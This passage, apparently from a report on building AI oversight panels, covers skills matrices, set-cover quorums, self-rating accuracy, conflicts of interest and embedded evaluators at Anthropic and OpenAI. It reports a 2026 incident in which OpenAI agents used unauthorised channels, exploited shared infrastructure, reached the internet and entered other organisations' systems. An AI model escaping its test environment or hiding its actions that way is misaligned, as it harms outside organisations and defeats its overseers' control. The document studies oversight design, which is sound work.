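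Ordinary absences cause the same problem. If each member is independently available for 90% of decisions, B, C and F are all available for 72.9% of them. The other four can cover loss of control, audit and governance between them 97.2% of the time. The panel therefore has a specialist in every area for only about 71% of decisions ($0.729 \times 0.972$), even though its matrix has no empty column.

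### The fewest members who cover every area

Knowing how few of the seven members can together cover all eight areas helps a panel set a quorum, the number of members who must attend for a decision to count, or choose a small team for a task. Computer scientists call finding this minimum the set cover problem. Young (2008), in *Greedy Set-Cover Algorithms*, defines it as finding the smallest number of sets, from a given collection, that together contain every element. Here each member is a set, and the elements are the areas in which the panel needs a specialist.

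On this panel, the smallest group that covers all eight areas has five members. B, C and F must be included because each is the only specialist in some area. Together they cover areas 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7. Nobody specialises in all three remaining areas (4, 6 and 8), but G and D, G and E, or A and E can cover them together.

There are 21 ways to choose five of the seven members, and only three cover every area. A quorum of "any five members" would therefore be a poor rule for this panel. A better rule would name the areas that must have a specialist present.

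A panel of seven has only 127 possible groups, and a computer can check them all instantly. Choosing seven people from 200 candidates is harder because there are about 2.3 trillion possible panels. The general problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large case.

People often use a shortcut instead, the greedy method, in which they repeatedly choose the person who adds the most uncovered areas. Suppose a body needs six areas and has three candidates, who specialise in {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6}. Someone using the greedy method would choose the first candidate, who adds four areas, and then need both of the others to cover areas 5 and 6. The body would have three members, although the second and third candidates could cover all six areas without the first. An appointments committee can make this mistake by starting with the most broadly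 qualified person and then choosing others to fill the gaps.

The greedy method can't go wrong without limit, however. If nobody specialises in more than $k$ areas, Young shows that it chooses at most $H_k$ times the smallest possible number of people, where

$$H_k = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{k}.$$

Each time the greedy method appoints someone, the proof divides one unit equally among the areas that person newly covers. The shares across all areas then add up to the number of people appointed.

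Suppose a member of the smallest possible team has $k$ specialisms. Each appointment the greedy method makes counts as 1, split equally among the areas it newly covers. Just before the greedy method covers the first of this member's areas, all $k$ are uncovered, so appointing this member would give each area a share of at most $1/k$. The greedy method always picks the appointment with the smallest share per area, so the first area's share is at most $1/k$. The next area's share is at most $1/(k-1)$, and so on up to 1 for the last. Each member of the smallest team therefore accounts for at most $H_k = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/k$ of the total.

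This limit grows slowly, roughly as $0.58 + \ln k$, according to algnotes' *Set Cover / greedy algorithm*. It is 1.5 for people with two specialisms, 2.08 for four and about 5.2 for a hundred. Young adds that no fast method has an essentially better guarantee for the general problem, under likely assumptions about what computers can do efficiently.

On the seven-member panel, the greedy method picks six people when five are enough if it breaks ties alphabetically. It takes A, then D, and then needs B, C, E and F for one area each. Starting with the single holders, B, C and F, avoids this, because the method then needs only two more members, however it breaks ties.

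The smallest team that covers every area is a poor target for the size of a panel. Any five members who cover everything here have only nine specialisms between them, so seven of the eight areas each depend on a single person. A small team can also overload its members. *Forming Coordinated Teams that Balance Task Coverage and Expert Workload* proposes leaving some skills uncovered to lighten the busiest expert's load. That may be acceptable when the skills overlap, but an oversight body can't leave security uncovered because its security specialist is busy.

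### Two specialists in each area

The panel's own standard requires two specialists in every area. In the set-cover version of this rule, each area $g$ has a demand $Q_g$, and the task is to find the smallest group $S$ for which

$$|\{i \in S : i \text{ specialises in } g\}| \ge Q_g \quad \text{for every area } g.$$

This is called set multicover, and it reduces to the ordinary set cover problem when every $Q_g$ is 1. The greedy method changes only slightly, counting the areas that still lack a first or second specialist.

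Having two specialists in each of eight areas takes 16 specialist ratings, and the panel has 13. It is one specialist short in each of areas 2, 3 and 7. A new panel would need at least eight people if nobody specialised in more than two areas, but the existing panel only has to fill these three gaps, which is a much smaller set-cover problem. One newcomer with all three specialisms would be enough. If no available candidate has more than two of them, the panel needs at least two newcomers.

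Shahbazi, Esmailpour and Sintos (2026), in *Weighted Set Multi-Cover on Bounded Universe and Applications in Package Recommendation*, study the case of many candidates and few areas. They describe an exact method whose running time grows as $n^{\ell+1}$ for $n$ candidates and $\ell$ areas. With 200 candidates and eight areas, that is about $5 \times 10^{20}$ steps, which seems impractical.

But this figure allows for areas that need as many specialists as there are candidates. If no area needs more than two, a program only has to track whether each one still needs none, one or two. That gives $3^8 = 6{,}561$ combinations, and trying 200 candidates against each takes about 1.3 million steps, which a laptop can do easily. A body with a short list of areas therefore doesn't need to rely on the greedy method. In experiments by Shahbazi and colleagues, the greedy method and another standard method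 chose groups that cost up to 1.3 times as much as theirs on real data, and up to twice as much on artificial data.

### Testing the map on the Hugging Face incident

A past incident shows whether the eight areas are the right ones. Suppose the invented panel had to decide what went wrong in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and whether OpenAI could restart its tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and gained access to other organisations' systems.

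| Area | What the panel would have to judge | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Model evaluation | Did the test reward solving the task by any route? | A, B |
| 2 Computer security | How did the agents get out, and would the repairs stop them? | B |
| 4 Loss of control | Did they hide what they were doing, and would they have gone further? | A, G |
| 5 Law | Whom did OpenAI have to inform, and by when? | D, F |
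| 6 Audit and risk | Which safeguards were running, and who had checked? | E, G |
| 7 Ethics and affected groups | What does OpenAI owe outsiders who never agreed to take part in its tests? | F |
| 8 Governance | Who heard the early warnings, and who could have ordered a stop? | D, E |

The incident involves every area except biological and chemical misuse. Four members, for example B, D, F and G, could cover the other seven areas. But any such team needs B. If B had to stand aside, nobody on the panel could judge how the agents had escaped.

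Security skills alone would not have been enough either. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, and that the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. A panel of security engineers might have repaired the test environment and left the models as likely to try to break out as before. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to advise on what the models did inside the networks, and two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026).

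The earlier account of OpenAI's monitors and the June warning showed that the audit and governance questions are just as important. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, and OpenAI's technical report concludes that guardrails in its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe.

An auditor would also look at the limits of the outside investigation. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the suspicious activity that staff noticed on 27 June and the server crash of 4 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that the three investigators worked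 at OpenAI for a total of six days. A narrow investigation is faster, but a panel that treated it as complete would miss the warnings.

The test also shows that the panel's list is missing a skill. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR asks, among other things, whether particular runs of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, had strengthened the bad behaviour. Someone can be excellent at measuring what a model does but unable to trace it to the model's training, so under the rule for separating skill areas, model training should be a ninth area. Incident response, which OpenAI plans to centralise and strengthen, might also be added, because the panel's list spreads that skill over security, audit and governance.

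Members can easily ask good questions about an incident after reading the investigations, so a fairer test would give them only what OpenAI's staff knew on 27 June and see whether anyone asks for the evaluation to stop. The panel needs a second case, real or invented, to test whether C is good at judging biological risks, because this incident can't show that.

### What self-ratings are worth

The quickest way to fill in a skills matrix is to ask members to rate themselves. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses that compared people's ratings of their own abilities with test scores, grades or supervisors' judgments. Across them, the correlation averaged 0.29 and ranged from 0.09 to 0.63.

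To see how weak that is, suppose that skill and self-rating follow the usual bell-shaped pattern (a bivariate normal distribution) with correlation $r$. If we pick two people at random, the one with the higher self-rating is really the more skilled with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

For $r = 0.29$ this is about 59%, not much better than tossing a coin. Even the best result, for competence in a foreign language, gives 72%. Zell and Krizan suggest that language learners judge themselves more accurately because they get constant feedback and their skill is easy to define.

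Overseeing AI is rarely simple or familiar work. Self-ratings were less accurate for complex tasks (0.20) than for simple ones (0.32), and slightly less accurate for unfamiliar tasks (0.26) than for familiar ones (0.32). Each comparison rests on only two meta-analyses, and many of the people studied were students, employees or athletes. Still, it would be surprising if senior people judged their grasp of a new and complex field much better than students judge their grades.

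A low correlation doesn't prove that people overrate themselves. If every member of a panel claimed exactly one level too many, the correlation would be perfect. Zell and Krizan make this point, but add that earlier research suggests overrating may be more common than underrating. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, also write that people tend to have overly favourable views of their abilities, partly because those who lack a skill have trouble recognising this. That is a problem for a matrix, since the members who know least about security may be the least able to recognise that.

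A few wrong ratings can do a lot of damage. Suppose each of the 13 specialist ratings on the invented panel has an independent 80% chance of being right. An area with two rated specialists then has at least one real specialist with probability 0.96, and an area with one has a real specialist with probability 0.8. All eight areas have one with probability

$$0.96^5 \times 0.8^3 = 0.42.$$

If each rating is 95% reliable, the figure rises to 85%.

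The remedy is to require evidence for every rating of 2 or 3. The flawed evaluation report suggested earlier could test both levels, if someone who knows the flaw marks the answers. The panel should record the evidence beside each rating so that a successor can check it. Self-ratings agreed better with objective tests (0.30) than with subjective judgments (0.22), perhaps because the judgments contained more error. A chair's impression of a colleague is therefore not a good substitute for a test.

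Self-ratings can still be a starting point. AFMA, an Australian financial industry association, agrees that boards shouldn't rely on them alone but wants to keep them as one of several tools. That seems reasonable if the questions are specific. Ratings of a specific ability had a correlation of 0.28 with performance, compared with 0.18 for general ratings, so "Could you find a flaw in this network plan?" is a better question than "How well do you know security?" The panel also doesn't need to test members on a subject they say they don't understand.

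### Vague labels

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises the country's banks, insurers and pension funds. Financial Newswire's *Some super boards deficient on investment skills* lists faults APRA found in how boards describe skills, including vague or narrow views of the skills needed, no thought about how to measure them, and no minimum for individual directors. APRA's *Governance review* (2025) reports that almost half of the mutual bank boards it covered had at most one director with current industry experience. A column labelled "industry knowledge" could easily hide this shortage if it counted people who had left banking twenty years before.

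APRA first proposed that each company document the skills it needs from the board as a whole and from each director. The skills should be measurable, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Raising the bar*. After consultation, APRA dropped the requirement for individual directors and kept the collective one, according to Mallesons' *APRA governance review update*. AICD, the Australian directors' institute, welcomed the focus on collective skills. APRA finalised its new standard in November 2026, and it takes effect in January 2028.

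A board can meet a collective requirement without publishing anything about individuals, which may make directors more candid. But it can't find out that it has only one security specialist unless someone rates each director's skills. An oversight body should therefore keep the individual ratings, even if it publishes only the totals.

Task descriptions like those in the table of levels are the main remedy for vague labels. A body can test whether its descriptions are clear by asking two people to rate the same member separately, using the same evidence. If one gives member F a 1 in security and the other gives a 3, the description needs rewriting before anyone relies on the rating.

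Some descriptions will stay vague because they concern character. APRA wanted the matrix to include "behavioural attributes". The Governance Institute, another Australian body, replies that its members expect every director to have these at the highest level, while skill levels can vary. This fits the earlier point that members can pool skills but not honesty. Behaviour is therefore better recorded separately, so that one member's expertise doesn't offset another's failure to speak up.

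### Equal weights

A body should never average the matrix's ratings across areas, because strength in one area can hide a gap in another. The seven members' ratings average 2.09. If B leaves and the panel appoints a specialist in law and governance whose ratings also add up to 16, the average stays at 2.09, but the panel has lost its only security specialist.

Counting gaps can mislead because it treats every missing specialist as equally serious. Without a second lawyer, the body may lose a week finding outside counsel, whereas without a second security specialist, it could have nobody to object when a company wants to restart a dangerous test.

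The panel can fix this by setting a separate demand for each area. Shahbazi and colleagues give the example of a software company that needs ten developers who know Python but only three who know PHP. A panel can set its demands with the earlier formula, using a smaller $\varepsilon$ where a mistake would be worse and a larger $u$ where conflicts of interest are common. If each security specialist misses 20% of decisions and the panel accepts a 1% risk of having none present, it needs three. If each lawyer misses 10% and the panel accepts a 10% risk because outside counsel is easy to find, it needs only one.

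The whole body should choose $\varepsilon$, because the choice is partly a judgment about which harms matter most. A security specialist will probably want the smallest number for security, and the ethicist may want it for ethics. Setting the demands before rating anyone makes it harder to tailor them to the existing members.

### Areas nobody thought to list

The most serious gap may be a skill that the map has no column for. Better ratings won't reveal it, because members can't rate themselves on a skill that nobody has named. The EU's call for its Scientific Panel listed eight areas, but none for law, ethics or governance, and the invented panel forgot about model training until it tried the map on a real incident.

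A body can estimate how much it has missed with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Two people who don't confer each list the skills that the coming decisions require. If the lists have $n_1$ and $n_2$ entries, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

If two people list 10 and 12 skills, with 8 in common, the estimated total is 15. They have named 14 different skills between them, so about one is probably missing. If they had only 5 in common, the estimate would be 24. They would have named 17, so about seven would probably be missing.

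The method assumes that the two lists are independent. If two engineers both forget the law, their lists would agree closely and the estimate would be too low. The method works better with an engineer and someone from a very different field, such as a lawyer or a person who works with victims of online fraud. Even then, it gives only a rough warning that skills are missing and can't show which ones.

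The body can keep a record of every question its members couldn't answer or had to send to someone else. Three unanswered questions about training methods in six months would be good evidence that the skills map needs a column for that subject. The body should also draw up a new list of skills when models gain new capabilities, the same trigger suggested earlier for reviewing its members.

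## How to close a gap without losing independence

The invented seven-member panel has eight ratings one level below the floor and is three specialists short. Training can raise the low ratings. If each takes 20 hours of reading and practice, the panel needs 160 hours in all, and no member needs more than 40. Training is much less likely to produce the missing specialists. A lawyer can probably learn within weeks to ask what else a security flaw would allow, but finding the flaw unaided in a company's logs takes years of practice.

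An oversight body has several other ways to get that depth. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Remedy | Time until it helps | Main cost | Depth gained | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit a member | Several months | A seat, and a share of every discussion | Specialist | Few candidates are independent, and a poor choice is hard to undo |
| Train members | Weeks to months | Members' time | Usually the floor | Members overrate what they have learned |
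| Hire permanent staff | Several months | Salaries | Specialist, all year round | Members leave the judging to staff |
| Retain an adviser | Weeks to arrange, then days | A yearly fee | Specialist | The adviser wants the contract renewed |
| Call an expert for one case | Days to weeks | A single fee | Specialist, on one question | The body doesn't ask, or asks too late |
| Use a reserve list | Days to weeks | Keeping the list and its conflict checks current | Specialist | People's skills age and their ties change while they wait |

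Only member B covers computer security on the invented panel. More training for B wouldn't help, because nobody would cover the area when B was absent. If B only misses the odd meeting, a retained adviser may be enough. If B is about to leave, the panel should start recruiting and use the adviser until the new member arrives. European bank boards can also divide responsibilities differently, which is free but adds no knowledge.

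Permanent staff suit work that goes on between meetings, such as reading incident reports every week. They have to answer to the oversight body, because if the company's managers decide their pay and promotion, the staff will depend on management.

The EU can use its reserve list only to replace members of the Scientific Panel. A smaller body could write a more useful rule, under which someone on its own reserve list takes a recused member's place for one decision and votes on it.

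### When borrowed expertise counts

A panel with no virologist does not cover biology just by having one it can call, because she isn't in the room when members decide what needs discussing. Once called, she can analyze a bad test just as well without a vote, and American biosafety committees already get some of their expertise from consultants.

Borrowed expertise should therefore count only under three conditions:

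1. The body knows when to ask.
2. It can choose the adviser without management.
3. Its members understand the answer well enough to reject it.

A failure of any one is enough to waste the advice. Suppose members recognise that they need a virologist 70% of the time, find one with no bias towards the developer 80% of the time, and act correctly on good advice 80% of the time. If she notices 90% of flawed tests, the panel catches

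$$0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.40,$$

or 40% of them. A rule that requires a virologist's report on every model above a set capability threshold would raise this to 58%, because members would no longer have to notice the need. An unbiased virologist with a seat would get to 72%, since her colleagues would still have to act on what she told them.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting company Accenture is a good test of these conditions. Anthropic named Accenture its first embedded evaluator, an outside examiner that works inside the company. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide, Anthropic will fund the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Suppose the safety committee on Anthropic's board wanted to treat Accenture as its own expert.

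Directors can notice that they need help even if Anthropic is paying, but the contract may limit what they can ask. The planned work includes model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. If the directors wanted to know whether a monitor had run last month, they would need the right to add that question without management's consent.

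**Choosing the adviser.** Accenture fails this condition if management picked it. The joint business would be a problem even if the directors had picked it. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter against significant commercial ties of this kind. Anthropic's own test, set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. A consultancy of Accenture's size might not depend on any single client, but the people who run the joint business would be unlikely to welcome a report that damaged it.

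An answer from a paid adviser is harder for directors to understand, because they have to look for what the report leaves out as well as for mistakes in it. A director who has the minimum skills required of every member could ask which tests Accenture wanted to run but didn't.

An adviser can be independent even if the company pays. American audit committees hire their own advisers at the company's expense. A safety committee could do the same with an evaluator that has no other business with the company, provided that only the committee can set the questions and end the contract.

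### What became of the embedded evaluators

In September 2026, two AI companies pledged to go further than hiring a consultant. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted this access. Outsiders had often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

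Anthropic announced its first team of independent evaluators in October. NDTV reports that six employees of METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can object to these redactions in public without revealing the redacted material. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague.

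Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. It has the lowest of three tiers of access, which limits evaluators to narrow investigations and requires them to get approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access. The board's safety committee could especially use SecureBio's help because none of its members has a documented background in biological weapons.

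A separate METR study shows that such access can reveal much that the public may never see. Over about 11 weeks, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff to find out how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a fair reason to withhold evidence from competitors, but not from the company's own directors.

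METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A board committee that receives both opinions has to decide which experts to believe, and it can't do that by hiring more experts and deferring to them.

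OpenAI named four assessors in November. The assessors and OpenAI described the tasks and terms in announcements that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
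| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitors | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests catch deception and manipulation | Six weeks, without pay |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

The published terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that nobody can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards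 for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to interview staff it hasn't approved in advance. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomes the programme but also concludes that it doesn't meet the pledge.

The four assessors also do little to fill the gaps in OpenAI's safety committee. All four work on how models behave and whether anyone would catch bad behaviour, which is the field of the committee's two strongest technical members, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano. None of their assignments deals with biological weapons, mental health or law.

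However, Transluce will give the committee the complete findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version, and can take concerns to it directly if OpenAI's executives don't resolve them, which is very useful to the committee. Apollo's arrangement is weaker on information from conversations with staff, which Apollo can't publish unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least report the refusal.

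### Ties to the industry

Many people who understand frontier models work for or own shares in the companies that build them. In the earlier pool of 200 evaluation specialists, 180 had disqualifying ties. Suppose 80 of these work for an AI company, 60 have no tie except shares, and 40 own no shares but left an AI company within the past two years, 20 of them more than a year ago.

| Rule | Specialists still eligible |
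|---|---|
| Disclosure only | 200 |
| Ban on current employees | 120 |
| Ban on employees and shareholders | 60 |
| The same bans and a one-year cooling-off period | 40 |
| The same bans and a two-year cooling-off period | 20 |

If the 60 shareholders can sell their shares before they join, even the strictest rule leaves 80 people instead of 20. A body should therefore ask candidates to sell before it turns them away, though shares in an unlisted company may be hard to sell.

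**Disclosure** keeps everyone eligible but only warns people that a bias may exist. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from the employees of frontier developers, but it accepts, and discloses, substantial free use of the companies' models. Readers who know this still can't tell whether the free use softened a conclusion.

Recusal works better for a public panel than for a company's own committee. If a panel divides its decisions equally among five developers, a specialist with ties to one of them misses a fifth of the decisions. On a committee that oversees only that developer, the same person would have to stand aside every time. Company committees therefore need to bar anyone who currently works for the company or owns its shares, while a public panel can often rely on recusal.

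Cooling-off periods can apply before someone joins an oversight body or after they leave it. A wait before joining gives old loyalties time to fade, but the person's knowledge also goes out of date. If members must instead wait after leaving before they can work for the company they oversaw, the body doesn't lose current knowledge, but the rule may put off some candidates. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have used such a rule when one of its trustees left to become a senior manager at the company. OpenAI's protocols for assessors have included conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

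Rules about money and jobs don't cover friendships. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. He also argues that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time.

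METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the warning threshold is some evidence that friendships don't determine its findings, though a single mild disagreement can't prove much. METR's reliance on Anthropic for access is harder to address, because no rule about METR's own conduct would stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement. An oversight body with power over releases could help by refusing to approve a model until the evaluators have seen what they asked for.

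### What Illinois requires of auditors

Access will depend less on goodwill in Illinois, where the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes it as the first American law to do so. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must check whether the developer complies with the Act and assess its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

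The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier AI safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. An ordinary accounting firm would need technical staff to qualify, and a machine-learning laboratory would have to learn how to audit. The White House accord sets no comparable test for its board committees.

An Illinois audit could give an oversight body good evidence about whether a developer ran its controls. It would be weaker evidence that a model is safe, because the auditor checks compliance. The Act makes developers adopt a safety framework, and a developer could follow its framework fully after setting the thresholds too high. The developer also hires the auditor, so a board committee that wants to rely on the audit should ask to choose the auditor itself.

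### What another seat costs

Each new member makes the body harder to run, even though recruiting looks like the most thorough remedy. If the invented panel grew from seven members to nine, the number of pairs who must understand one another would rise from 21 to 36. Each member's equal share of a two-hour meeting would fall from 17 minutes to 13. The yearly risk of a leak would rise from 13% to 17%, based on the earlier figures for keeping secrets. The new members would also have to reach the minimum level in all eight areas, which would add to the cost of training.

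Who takes a seat matters more than how many seats there are. In the earlier voting examples, with one specialist who was right 90% of the time and other members who were right 70% of the time, a panel of five reached 89%, barely more than the 86.8% for a panel of three. Replacing one of the smaller panel's non-specialists with a second specialist would raise its figure to

$$0.9^2 + 2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.936,$$

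without adding anyone. This fits the simulations by Grim and colleagues, in which smaller groups favoured the best performers over a random mix. A body with a gap should therefore first see whether a term is about to end, and add a seat only if it can't wait or can't spare anyone.

### How fast skills age

A specialist can also stop being one without leaving. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every four months. If that continues, a two-year term covers six doublings:

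$$2^{24/4} = 2^6 = 64.$$

A member appointed when models could complete one-hour tasks would finish the term overseeing models that complete 64-hour tasks, more than a week and a half of full-time work. Progress at Anthropic has also sped up. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's benchmark scores had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

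Company law and the habits of good auditors change slowly, and a flawed argument about risk is still flawed two years later, so the member's knowledge doesn't become 64 times less useful. Knowledge of which tests are too easy and which safeguards fail ages much faster. Even current specialists can fall behind. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, admitted that the field lacks good ways to understand many AI agents working together. His team had so much material that it left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident.

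Specialist ratings should therefore expire. If the length of task doubles every $d$ months and a body is willing to let it grow by a factor $c$ before it tests a member again, the rating should last

$$T = d \log_2 c$$

months. With $d = 4$ and $c = 4$, a rating in model evaluation or computer security lasts eight months. A rating in law might last two years, unless an important statute changes first. The member could renew a technical rating by finding the flaw in a recent evaluation report.

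The same arithmetic applies to cooling-off periods. The length of task that AI models can complete grows by a factor of $2^{1.5}$, or about 2.8, during a six-month wait, and by a factor of 64 during a two-year wait. Someone who spends the wait testing models at a university or a nonprofit falls behind much less than someone who stops working in the field.

### When to review the map

If a gap opens at a random moment between reviews that are $T$ months apart, it goes unnoticed for $T/2$ months on average. If the remedy then takes $R$ months, the gap stays open for

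$$\frac{T}{2} + R$$

months. When recruitment takes six months, a yearly review leaves the average gap open for a year. A review every four months, once per doubling, cuts this to eight months, but six of those go on recruitment, so still more frequent reviews would gain little. A body that can bring in a retained adviser within a month closes the gap after three months, at least for the time being.

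The body should review its map at once, without waiting even four months, when a member acquires a conflict of interest, a new law changes what the body has to judge, or an outside evaluator thinks a model may have crossed a capability threshold. These triggers add to those already suggested, such as a member's departure or a model's new capabilities.

The evaluator's opinion should be enough for the body to start looking for a specialist, because the company may be slow to accept that a model has crossed a threshold. If the body waited for the company to agree, it might start looking only after it needed one.

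The end of a term is predictable, so the search for a successor can start six months before it. By the time the successor arrives, AI models may complete tasks almost three times as long as when the search began. The appointments committee should base the job description on the decisions it expects the body to face in six months, and stagger members' terms so that it never has to replace every specialist at once.
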